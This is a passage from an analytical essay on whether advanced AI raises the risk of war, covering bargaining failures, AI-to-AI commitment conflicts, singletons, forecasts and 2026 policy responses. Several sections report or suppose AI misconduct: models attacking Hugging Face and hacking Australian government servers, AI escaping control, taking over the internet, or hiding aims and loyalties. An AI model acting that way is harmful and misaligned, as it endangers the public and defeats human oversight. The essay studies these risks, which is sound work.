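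A simple example puts numbers on Drexler's argument. Suppose two states each hold half of today's resources, and each values every doubling of its holdings equally (logarithmic utility). If total resources grow by half, an equal split gives each state 1.5 times its current holdings, while seizing 90 per cent of the total would give one state 2.7 times. To try for the larger share, a state would accept up to a 59 per cent chance of ending up with only its current holdings. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each state 1,000 times its current holdings, while seizing 90 per cent would give one state 1,800 times, and a state would accept that risk only up to 8 per cent.

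This argument works only if war endangers the growth itself. Suppose the fight would be quick and do little damage, and the winner would get 90 per cent and the loser 10 per cent. On the same logarithmic scale, a state would prefer to fight whenever it put its chance of winning above about 73 per cent, however rich the world had become. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might see its position this way.

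Drexler recognises that the logarithm gives his argument limited support. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in income from $100 million to $200 million is worth as much as one from $100,000 to $200,000, and he points out that most people would care far more about the second. That is probably true of people who want to buy things, but less obviously true of governments, which also want resources so they can be stronger than others. Drexler accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He also believes that a state could be secure beside a much richer one, but he leaves the argument for that, on which a good deal depends, to later work.

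### What would stay scarce

The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026) that AI cannot end scarcity. His argument concerns positional goods, a term the economist Fred Hirsch used in 1976. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal 2025) defines them as scarce goods whose supply cannot be increased, or can be increased only slightly, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Some have physical limits, such as paintings by old masters and unspoilt landscapes. Others have social limits. A status symbol loses its point when everyone owns one, and a beach is no longer undiscovered once enough tourists have found it.

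Status is the clearest case among states. If the United States and China both became a thousand times richer, still only one of them could be the leading power. Competition of this kind also tends to be wasteful. Tyssedal describes people who spend longer and longer in education to compete for the same few top jobs. Arms races work the same way, because two states that both double their forces spend heavily and leave their relative strength unchanged.

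Territory is scarce for a different reason. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) predicts that computers and robots will become cheaper as factories make more of them, while space on Earth will probably rise in value because nobody can reproduce it. Engineers might build artificial islands or settlements in orbit, but these wouldn't satisfy a state that wanted Jerusalem or Taiwan. A state that has plenty of land can still want a particular piece of someone else's. Russia was already the world's largest country when it invaded Ukraine.

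Control of the future may be the hardest of the three to share, because some aims concern what happens everywhere. Two powers could divide the planets and each run its own half as it liked. But a government that considers it monstrous to create conscious machines for hard labour will object even if this happens only on the other side's planets, and a religious movement may want everyone's descendants to be believers.

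A good can stay scarce without anyone fighting over it. People usually compete for old master paintings at auctions and for top jobs in interviews, and even when a prize is fixed, there can be a bargain that both sides prefer to war. But abundance could make such bargains harder to reach. A government that already had everything factories could make would have little use for money or trade offered as compensation. It might accept only a concession on status or territory, which the other side would be just as reluctant to give.

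Distribution also matters. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), an economic model of automation, finds that people could consume a lot while a small group of owners kept most of the access to whatever remained scarce. Abolishing money would change who held claims to land, for example, but it would not create more land.

### Promises that hold

Even if people still had things to fight over, superintelligence might help them settle. Of the three bargaining failures, private information looks the easiest to remove. Two AI negotiators could each study one side's secrets, agree on terms and then erase what they had learned, revealing only the terms. AI systems could also let rivals inspect copies of them until the rivals understood what the systems had committed to do. Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni suggest this in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), written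 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proves a theorem about computer programs that can read one another's code. Each program can commit to disclosing its private information only if the others meet certain terms. The theorem gives conditions under which the programs can reach an outcome that is efficient, meaning that no alternative would be better for all of them, even when judged with all private information known. In practice, the programs would need some assurance that the code they were reading was genuine. A government could hand over a doctored copy of its AI, and even a genuine copy would not reveal a submarine if the AI had no information about it.

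Commitment problems are more serious, because openness alone would not solve them. Clifton and colleagues describe a "value handshake", in which two AI systems build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the earlier example of preventive war, a successor that wanted to pay B its 400 over the ten periods would have prevented the war. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI might even rewrite its own goals to bargain and promise more effectively. Others would need to be able to observe those goals at least in part.

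The same technique could also make a threat binding, and Miller and colleagues include blackmail among its uses. It would share Plan A's difficulty, since a treaty system that either government could switch off would bind neither of them. The two sides would also have to build the system before either was far ahead. Clifton and colleagues list the pressures of that early period among the main reasons capable AI systems might still fight.

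If promises did become binding, an indivisible prize would no longer have to cause a war, because the loser of Powell's lottery would have to accept the result. But some people would refuse to gamble on a holy city at any odds. Others might value the fight itself or the enemy's suffering, and if one side prefers war to every possible deal, no negotiator, however intelligent, can find a deal that both sides would accept.

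### A world with one ruler

A singleton would end war between states without needing to settle anyone's disputes. Nick Bostrom's definition, which Zweibelson quotes in *The Singleton Paradox*, covers any agency that can solve all the major problems of global coordination, whether or not it looks like a government. It could be a world federation with courts, a dictator with an obedient superintelligence, or a superintelligence that obeyed nobody.

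All three could have the same record of deaths in war, so that record is a poor guide to whether life under them would be tolerable. Zweibelson imagines people living in something like a zoo, safe and well kept, behind bars they cannot perceive. Coercion that nobody dared to resist would cause no casualties. The federation and the dictatorship differ in whether people can replace those who govern. Even an institution that nobody could overthrow might let voters replace its leaders.

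Supremacy doesn't guarantee internal peace either. Rome ended most wars between the peoples around the Mediterranean, but in AD 69 its generals fought one another for the throne, and four men held it within a year. A superintelligence would not grow old, so it might avoid disputes over succession. But if it took instructions, the people close to it could still fight over who gave them.

The larger danger is how a singleton would come about. Zweibelson imagines the United States, Israel and China all close to building one. The first to succeed might persuade the others to give up and protect everyone in return, or it might start a nuclear war to remove them. He expects the first superintelligence to stop any rival from reaching the same point. If two singletons emerged and one cared only about its own nation, he expects a total war that humans on either side would probably not direct.

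Zweibelson believes that people could not comprehend a superintelligence, so he should be less sure of what it would do to its rivals. His argument about how the governments that are behind would respond is stronger. He points out that nuclear deterrence has so far relied on a shared human outlook, and he asks whether other nuclear powers would keep to the existing balance of deterrence with a state that had handed its defence to a superintelligence.

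*The Polarity Problem* suggests that a world with several AGI systems would tend to be safer than one with a single system. It assumes that the systems seek power and improve themselves if they can. If so, one reason to prefer several is that the others could resist any one of them. But systems strong enough to do that could also fight each other.

### Wars between AI systems

Clifton and colleagues argue that capability alone may not prevent costly conflicts, which they define as conflicts where some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. They dispute the view that superintelligent systems would never fight because they would be clever enough to find a deal that both preferred. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, also from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers AI systems that bargain by making commitments. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that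 nobody has private information, which removes two of the usual explanations for war.

Such systems could still end up at war even if each knew exactly how strong the other was and kept its word. Suppose two of them have to divide 100. Each can stay flexible or bind itself irrevocably to fight unless it gets 70. If both stay flexible, they take 50 each. If only one binds itself, the other does best to accept 30, since a war would leave each with 10. If both bind themselves before either learns what the other has done, neither can back down and they fight.

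This can happen even if neither system is reckless. A system does better by binding itself if it thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If both bind themselves half the time, they will fight in a quarter of their disputes, and each will get 40 on average. They would be more careful if war were more destructive. If war left each with a loss of 90, each would bind itself only one time in seven, and they would fight in about 2 per cent of disputes, which could still lead to a catastrophe over many disputes.

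Systems that could read each other's code might do better with conditional commitments than with fixed demands. For example, each could commit to accepting half if the other does the same. But the systems might have different standards of fairness. One might accept only an equal division, while the other might accept only shares in proportion to the number of people each system serves. Their conditions would then conflict, just as fixed demands can.

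*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explores another remedy, in which the systems would agree in advance to replace war with something less damaging if their demands were incompatible. The agenda describes a version that leaves no system worse off than if it had given in completely. In the example, each system would get at least 30 instead of 10 when their demands were incompatible.

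Making collisions less damaging could encourage harder bargaining. If a collision gave each system exactly 30, neither could lose by demanding 70, so both might always do so. Each would then get 30, less than the 40 it could expect when collisions led to war. The remedy therefore works only if the systems do not raise their demands when the penalty falls. According to the agenda, the existing results depend on assumptions that need more study.

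Clifton and colleagues warn that a conflict between AI systems could be terrible by human standards while the systems fighting it lost little. A system that lost only replaceable equipment might consider its losses minor even if the war destroyed several cities.

### Attack and defence in space

The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so industry in space could eventually grow far larger than industry on Earth. The first power to claim the resources of space might turn a temporary lead into a permanent one without fighting. If several powers settled space, their chances of coexisting would depend heavily on whether attack or defence had the advantage.

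Physics gives some advantages to both attackers and defenders. An object weighing one kilogram and travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would carry as much energy as 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. A planet could not move out of the way, and if the object came from four light-years away, roughly the distance of the nearest star, it would arrive only about 15 days after the light from its launch. But at that speed, even a grain of dust weighing a milligram would strike the object with the energy of 130 tonnes of TNT, so a defender might protect itself with clouds of dust. Conquest would be harder than destruction, because an invader would have to slow down and fight far from home with information that was years old.

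If defence had the advantage, a small power could keep its own star system beside a much larger neighbour, and Drexler's claim that unequal wealth need not threaten anyone would hold. If attack had the advantage, each power would have reason to strike first, unless enough of the victim's forces would survive to retaliate. The powers could instead form a common government, but that would bring back the problems of a singleton. Distance would add to the danger, because two powers four light-years apart could each make an irrevocable threat years before hearing of the other's.

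In the discussion of *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a commenter paraphrases Drexler's view that the balance between offence and defence is not entirely fixed by nature. Governments have usually found it hard to tell a defensive build-up from an offensive one. If a power could prove that the systems it was building could only be used for defence, others could build the same kind without alarming their neighbours.

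### A peace treaty beforehand

Most of these remedies would arrive with superintelligence or later, after the years when governments would need them most. *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Draper, 2020) proposes that states make peace before superintelligence emerges. The treaty would formally abolish declarations of war and try to end existing conflicts, including civil wars and cold wars. It would also seek to prevent a pre-emptive war against an emerging superintelligence and to restrain the superintelligence from waging war for a state or for itself.

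Draper hoped that a breakthrough in nuclear fusion, which he expected between about 2025 and 2035, would provide the occasion. His model was the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed American proposal to put atomic energy under United Nations control. The breakthrough he named was a "burning plasma", a fusion reaction that supplies most of its own heat. An American laboratory reported one in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine, though not in a machine that could run a power station.

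Draper admits that his strategy cannot cope with non-state actors. This is a serious gap if AI gives small groups the destructive power that Joy feared. The private companies that build the most capable systems are also non-state actors, though governments can at least regulate them. The treaty also would not bind a superintelligence that had escaped control.

States may also ignore the treaty. The United Nations Charter has prohibited aggressive war since 1945, yet Draper cites a list of 63 conflicts since 1946 that each killed more than 25,000 people, nearly 30 million in all. Signing another treaty would do little to restrain a government that expected to be unbeatable within a year. The treaty would be more useful if it gave inspectors access to data centres while the leading states still had roughly equal power, because each state could then see a rival pulling ahead while there was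 still time to bargain.

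## How likely is large-scale violence, and how can anyone tell?

Whether a treaty or an inspection scheme is worthwhile depends partly on how much violence to expect without it. Some large-scale violence is certain, because it happens every year. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's latest annual count (*UCDP*, 2026) lists 65 armed conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one state, the most since its records begin in 1946. Thirteen killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Eight of the 65 were between states, up from two in 2023. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) uses the same data but puts the total above 255,000, so even last year's death toll is uncertain by about 10,000.

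As far as anyone knows, AI did not start any of these conflicts. It is harder to estimate how much violence AI would add, above all by causing a great-power war. The United States, China and Russia did not fight one another in any of the eight conflicts between states. Nobody has observed a transition to superintelligence, so estimates have to come from older wars or from people's judgement.

### Great-power wars since 1495

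The political scientist Jack Levy counted 64 wars between great powers from 1495 to 1975, or about one every seven and a half years. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any ten years would be about 74 per cent. From 1815 to 1914 there were only four: the Crimean War and three wars among Austria, France and Prussia. Russia's war with Japan would be a fifth if Japan already counted as a great power. Four wars in a century implies a chance of about 33 per cent per decade.

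There have been no great-power wars since the Korean War ended in 1953. After 73 years without one, Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance as equally likely, gives a 12 per cent chance of a great-power war in the next ten years. The choice of years alone therefore lowers the estimate from 74 to 12 per cent. The recent years probably deserve the most weight, because there would have been only about a 5 per cent chance of so long a peace if the nineteenth-century rate had continued after 1953.

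Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined for lasting reasons, among them trade, democracy and a growing distaste for violence. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured the risk of war by how often pairs of states that could realistically fight each other used force, rather than by deaths as a share of world population, which can fall simply because the population grows. He found no steady decline before the end of the Cold War, and no sign that wars had become less likely to grow enormous once they began. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset found that the peace since 1945 would have to last another century or more before it could be clearly distinguished from chance.

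Pinker and Braumoeller are partly answering different questions. Pinker's best evidence concerns wars between great powers, which are too rare to affect Braumoeller's figures much. Both could be right, because such wars may now start less often and the next one could still be the worst in history.

The reliability of the 12 per cent estimate also depends on why the peace has lasted. If nuclear deterrence is the main reason, AI that could find and destroy a large arsenal would make the record since 1953 a poor guide to the future. Fearon doubts that AI could do this. If he is right, 12 per cent per decade is a reasonable starting point before any adjustment for AI.

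### Allison's sixteen rivalries

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) gives a higher figure. Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, looked for cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. He found 16, and 12 of them ended in war. Many writers on the United States and China quote this result, and it seems to fit a contest over AI, in which one country might overtake another very quickly.

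Critics such as the political scientist Steve Chan object to how Allison chose his cases. Allison counts Japan as a rising power that went to war, but in 1941 its economy was far smaller than that of the United States and was not about to overtake it. He also counts the Second World War as two of his 12 wars, one for Germany and one for Japan, although the two were closely connected. Some of his peaceful cases are doubtful as well. One is the rise of reunified Germany in the 1990s, when Germany was an ally of Britain and France and had no nuclear weapons.

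Peaceful transitions are also easier to overlook, because historians write fewer books about them. China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010, for example, without a war. If Allison had missed five peaceful cases, the share ending in war would fall from 75 to 57 per cent.

Even the original figure is less alarming than it sounds, because these rivalries lasted for decades. A 75 per cent chance of war spread evenly over 50 years is about 24 per cent per decade. Both of Allison's cases since 1945 ended peacefully, which again suggests that nuclear weapons affected the risk of war. But none of the 16 shifts was as fast as an intelligence explosion might be, and in Powell's account fast shifts make preventive war attractive.

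### Whether industrialisation made war more common

Industrialisation is the closest earlier example of a technology that multiplied what states could produce and destroy. In Levy's data, great powers fought each other less often as Europe industrialised, but their wars became much deadlier. Railways and mass production let governments send millions of men to war and keep them fighting for years.

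Other data seem to point the other way, but they are not convincing evidence that full-scale wars have become more common. In 2012 the economic historians Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf reported that the number of pairs of countries in conflict had risen steadily from 1870 to 2001. They suggested that economic growth had made it cheaper for states to fight. Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Steve Pickering replied that many of these conflicts were shows of force in which nobody died, and that the number of countries had roughly quadrupled, which created many more pairs that could come into conflict.

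Neither count gives much weight to what happened to societies that had not industrialised. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns killed about 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 of its own men. European states conquered much of Africa and Asia in the nineteenth century partly because they had become able to win such battles with so few losses.

If AI follows this pattern, the great powers might fight each other no more often, but with worse results, and countries without advanced AI might become easier to conquer. Industrialisation is only one precedent, though, and the diplomacy that followed Napoleon's defeat may explain some of the nineteenth century's calm. Industrialisation also took more than a century, which gave rivals time to copy the leader, and they might not have that time with AI.

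### What forecasters expect

In November and December 2025, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked 447 specialists in strategy and forecasting from 72 countries whether there would be another world war within ten years, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2036*, 2026). According to IFLScience, 41.2 per cent said yes and the rest said no. The share who said yes was about the same a year earlier (Atlantic Council, *Welcome to 2035*, 2025). Of those who expected a world war, 43 per cent thought it would probably begin around Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea.

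The 41 per cent is the share of experts who said they expected a world war, not the probability they gave it. If all 447 had put the chance at 45 per cent, the share would have been zero, and if they had all put it at 55 per cent, it would have been 100 per cent. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) drew its respondents from the Council's own network, and about half were Americans and three-quarters were over 50. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but it provides no median probability.

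That same November, the Council on Foreign Relations asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of thirty possible crises. In its summary, the council warns of a crisis between China and Taiwan and of a disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack on American infrastructure. Either could happen without a great-power war.

Forecasts of mass death from AI are more precise, but they use a very high threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's expert panel. The panel began in 2025 with about 340 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. The institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end.

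| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Recent AI results in mathematics fit the rapid scenario better, but robots are still far from matching the best people at physical tasks.

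A tenth of today's population is more than 800 million people. The Second World War killed between 2 and 4 per cent of the people then alive, so a war that killed the same share today would fall below that threshold, as would a war over Taiwan that killed ten million. But the forecasts also include deaths from accidents and other causes that involve no organised force. For both reasons, they are a poor estimate of the chance of large-scale violence, which could be much higher.

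Four years earlier, the institute had held a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, which Hadshar describes. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 12 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 2.1 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 and 0.38 per cent. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and had the two groups discuss their reasons, but neither group persuaded the other, according to Astral Codex Ten.

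The organisers later checked some of the short-term forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is a modest reason to discount the lower estimates of danger.

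*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher numbers, obtained from 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The question, which MIT FutureTech reproduces, covered 2025 to 2030 and assumed that governments and companies would continue as they were. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The figure for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was 21 per cent, according to a chart in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

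That figure is an average, which a few extreme answers can raise a lot. If nine experts said 1 per cent and one said 100, the average would be about 11 and the median 1. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would also count. For comparison, the institute's panel saw at most a one in four chance of any AI-driven event killing 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2031.

Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, help mainly with the near future. Traders on Polymarket gave China only a small chance of invading Taiwan during 2025, and China did not invade. Markets would work less well for a question such as whether there will be a great-power war by 2050. Someone who thought war unlikely could pay 90 cents now to collect a dollar in 24 years if there was no war, a return of less than half a per cent a year. Few people would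 make that bet, so the market price might overstate the risk of war. The price of a contract on human extinction would probably understate the risk, because nobody could collect the winnings.

### Coxon's resignation

Most of these surveys attracted little public attention, unlike the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI. He announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving, and the post had more than 110 million views by the next day. In it, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people softened their language in public.

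Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, according to Fortune (2026).

Journalists then collected other people's estimates of the probability of doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, Elon Musk at up to 20 per cent and Dario Amodei at 25 per cent. Scribner added the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A photograph that Biddle includes shows protesters spinning a "Wheel of the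 Probability of Doom" outside Downing Street in London a week after the resignation.

Some people suspected that Anthropic was advertising the power of its products before selling shares. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. This makes it more likely that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong.

The estimates are also for different outcomes. Hubinger was estimating the chance of extinction within ten years. Amodei meant the chance that things go "really, really badly", which might include disasters that people survive. Others count a permanent loss of human control as doom, even if nobody dies. None of the estimates covers a war that kills 50 million people and leaves the survivors in control. Hinton himself told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

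### Whether the numbers are any use

Gunitsky objects that these estimates confuse risk, where people can calculate the odds, as in a lottery, with uncertainty, where they have no past cases to calculate them from. He places threats to human existence in the second category and says that giving a percentage for them creates "an illusion of precision". AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar argument. Forecasters have tried comparing AI with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows whether people can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

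Gunitsky allows people to use such numbers if everyone understands that they express personal confidence. It makes sense to go further and ask for them, because governments and companies have to act before the uncertainty goes away. An insurer has to set a premium for an AI company or refuse to cover it, and a government has to decide how much to spend on prevention even if it declines to name a probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025) accepts that nobody can list all the possible harms, but argues that companies or regulators will have to quantify the risk.

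In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new safety institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman, although he doesn't know how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He must mean a tenth of a percentage point, because reducing a 10 per cent risk by a thousandth of its size would save an expected 830,000 lives or so.

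His calculation also depends on a guess about how much good the work would do, which has no better evidence behind it than his first guess. Multiplying an invented improvement by the world's population could justify almost any project. It would be more careful to calculate how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile.

Suppose that delaying superintelligence would cause a million deaths, because new medicines would arrive later, and would reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth. The delay would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if the chance of extinction without a delay was above about 0.12 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 20 per cent should then both agree to the delay. If the delay would reduce the chance by only a thousandth, the threshold would rise to about 12 per cent, and only the second person should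 agree to it.

### How separate dangers combine

Governments also need a rough estimate of the total risk. Suppose that a war between states, an AI attack on people, armed resistance to a handover and a seizure of power each have a 5 per cent chance of causing large-scale violence during the transition. The chance that at least one of them does so depends on how the four risks are correlated.

Suppose four events each have a 5 per cent chance of happening. If no two can occur together, the chance of at least one is 20 per cent. If they are independent, it is about 18.5 per cent, because the chance of avoiding all four is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81.5 per cent. If they always occur together, it is only 5 per cent, but that is also the chance of all four.

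These risks are unlikely to be independent, because the same event could cause several of them. A rapid intelligence explosion would frighten rival states, and could also produce AI too capable for its makers to control and give a small group the means to seize power. Hubinger's estimate rests largely on the possibility of such an explosion. NDTV reports that he considers the risk from present models low but worries about AI that improves itself.

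Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion. If it happens, each of the four dangers has a 21 per cent chance, and otherwise each has a 1 per cent chance. Each still has a 5 per cent chance overall. If nothing else connects them, the chance of at least one is about 15 per cent, lower than if they were fully independent. But the chance of two or more rises from 1.4 to 4 per cent. A government fighting a foreign war would be badly placed to deal with a coup or an escaped AI as well.

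The dangers can also cause or prevent one another. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that armies at war might rush less trustworthy AI into service, which would make a loss of control more likely. A war that destroyed the chip factories would make it less likely. Kempkey and colleagues do not model such interactions, but they warn that treating the dangers separately understates the total when the dangers reinforce one another, and may count a shared cause more than once.

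In the example, the chance of at least one disaster would rise from 15 to 61 per cent if people learned that an intelligence explosion had begun, and would fall to 4 per cent if they could rule one out. Finding out whether one is coming would therefore improve the estimate more than refining the four separate figures. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts now think superintelligence could arrive as early as next year, as AI speeds up its own development.

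## Do the responses to the models of 2026 make violence less likely?

If superintelligence could arrive as early as next year, governments and companies have little time to reduce the danger of war. Most of their measures in 2026 aimed to keep AI under human control and addressed war only in passing, if at all. But a measure can affect the risk of war without mentioning it, for example by slowing a shift in power or letting rivals see what the other side is doing.

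### Slowing down from inside the companies

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by early August. OpenAI itself said that the world might need to pace AI at some point (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

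The letter is not binding, and it asks only for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. That ability would still have some value for peace. If a tool could prove to outsiders, including China, that American companies had slowed down, China would have less reason to act on a rumour of a breakthrough.

In June, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It argued that if one company paused alone, that would only change who was in the lead. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic thought a credible slowdown would need well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped.

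Dario Amodei went further in September, a few days after Coxon's resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first proposal at once, but the other two bound no one.

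His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at American companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve AI. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei's company is winning that competition and that the industry should not police itself.

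Amodei's plan would do most to prevent a conflict between AI and people, since developers would have more time to find a model's hidden aims. It might also make a coup harder, because evaluators inside a company would have some chance of noticing a model's hidden loyalty.

The effect on war between states is less clear. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American export controls on chips and the American lead in AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. According to the theory of preventive war, China would have a reason to attack early if the United States planned to stay ahead permanently, although a slower American advance would give China more time to catch up or bargain.

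### A ban in one country

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, announced a bill on 3 September. According to its official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

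The bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers would call AGI, and AI that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might therefore have to decide whether some existing models were already illegal.

Enforcing such a law inside the United States would need only ordinary police powers, because no AI company yet has an army of robots like the one in Critch and Tsimerman's story. The bill could also reduce violence at home by giving people who fear extinction or rule by machines a law to campaign for. People who think that politics can still stop superintelligence have less reason to throw petrol bombs.

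The bill would commit the United States to preventing superintelligence anywhere in the world. The sponsors name international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls as the means. In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is also relevant to enforcement abroad, because the United States has bombed a country over its nuclear programme. The sponsors don't propose force, but they don't explain what the United States would do if China or Russia refused to stop.

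### What Trump and Xi agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), but none of these agreements limits what AI either country may build.

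Even so, this response deals more directly with war than the others. During the visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert writes in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the incident raised the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without a political decision. If an American company's AI escaped and shut down part of China's power network, Chinese leaders would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered an attack. A call from Washington might persuade them to wait.

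A channel works only if someone answers and believes the caller. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that had ordered a cyberattack could also falsely blame an escaped AI, so the caller would need evidence, such as the AI company's computer logs. A channel can help prevent an accidental war, but it would not stop a deliberate attack by a state that correctly expected to fall far behind.

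The two presidents also see the danger differently. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Chinese warnings that American models are unsafe could make peace more or less likely. They might show that Beijing wants joint limits, but a country that is behind also gains if its rival slows down, so it could easily issue such warnings without wanting joint limits. China could also use them to justify the kind of sabotage that the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction describes.

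Days after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He had just signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, who promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits might catch an unsafe model, but China has no reason to rely on promises that American companies make to the American president.

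### Paris and the United Nations

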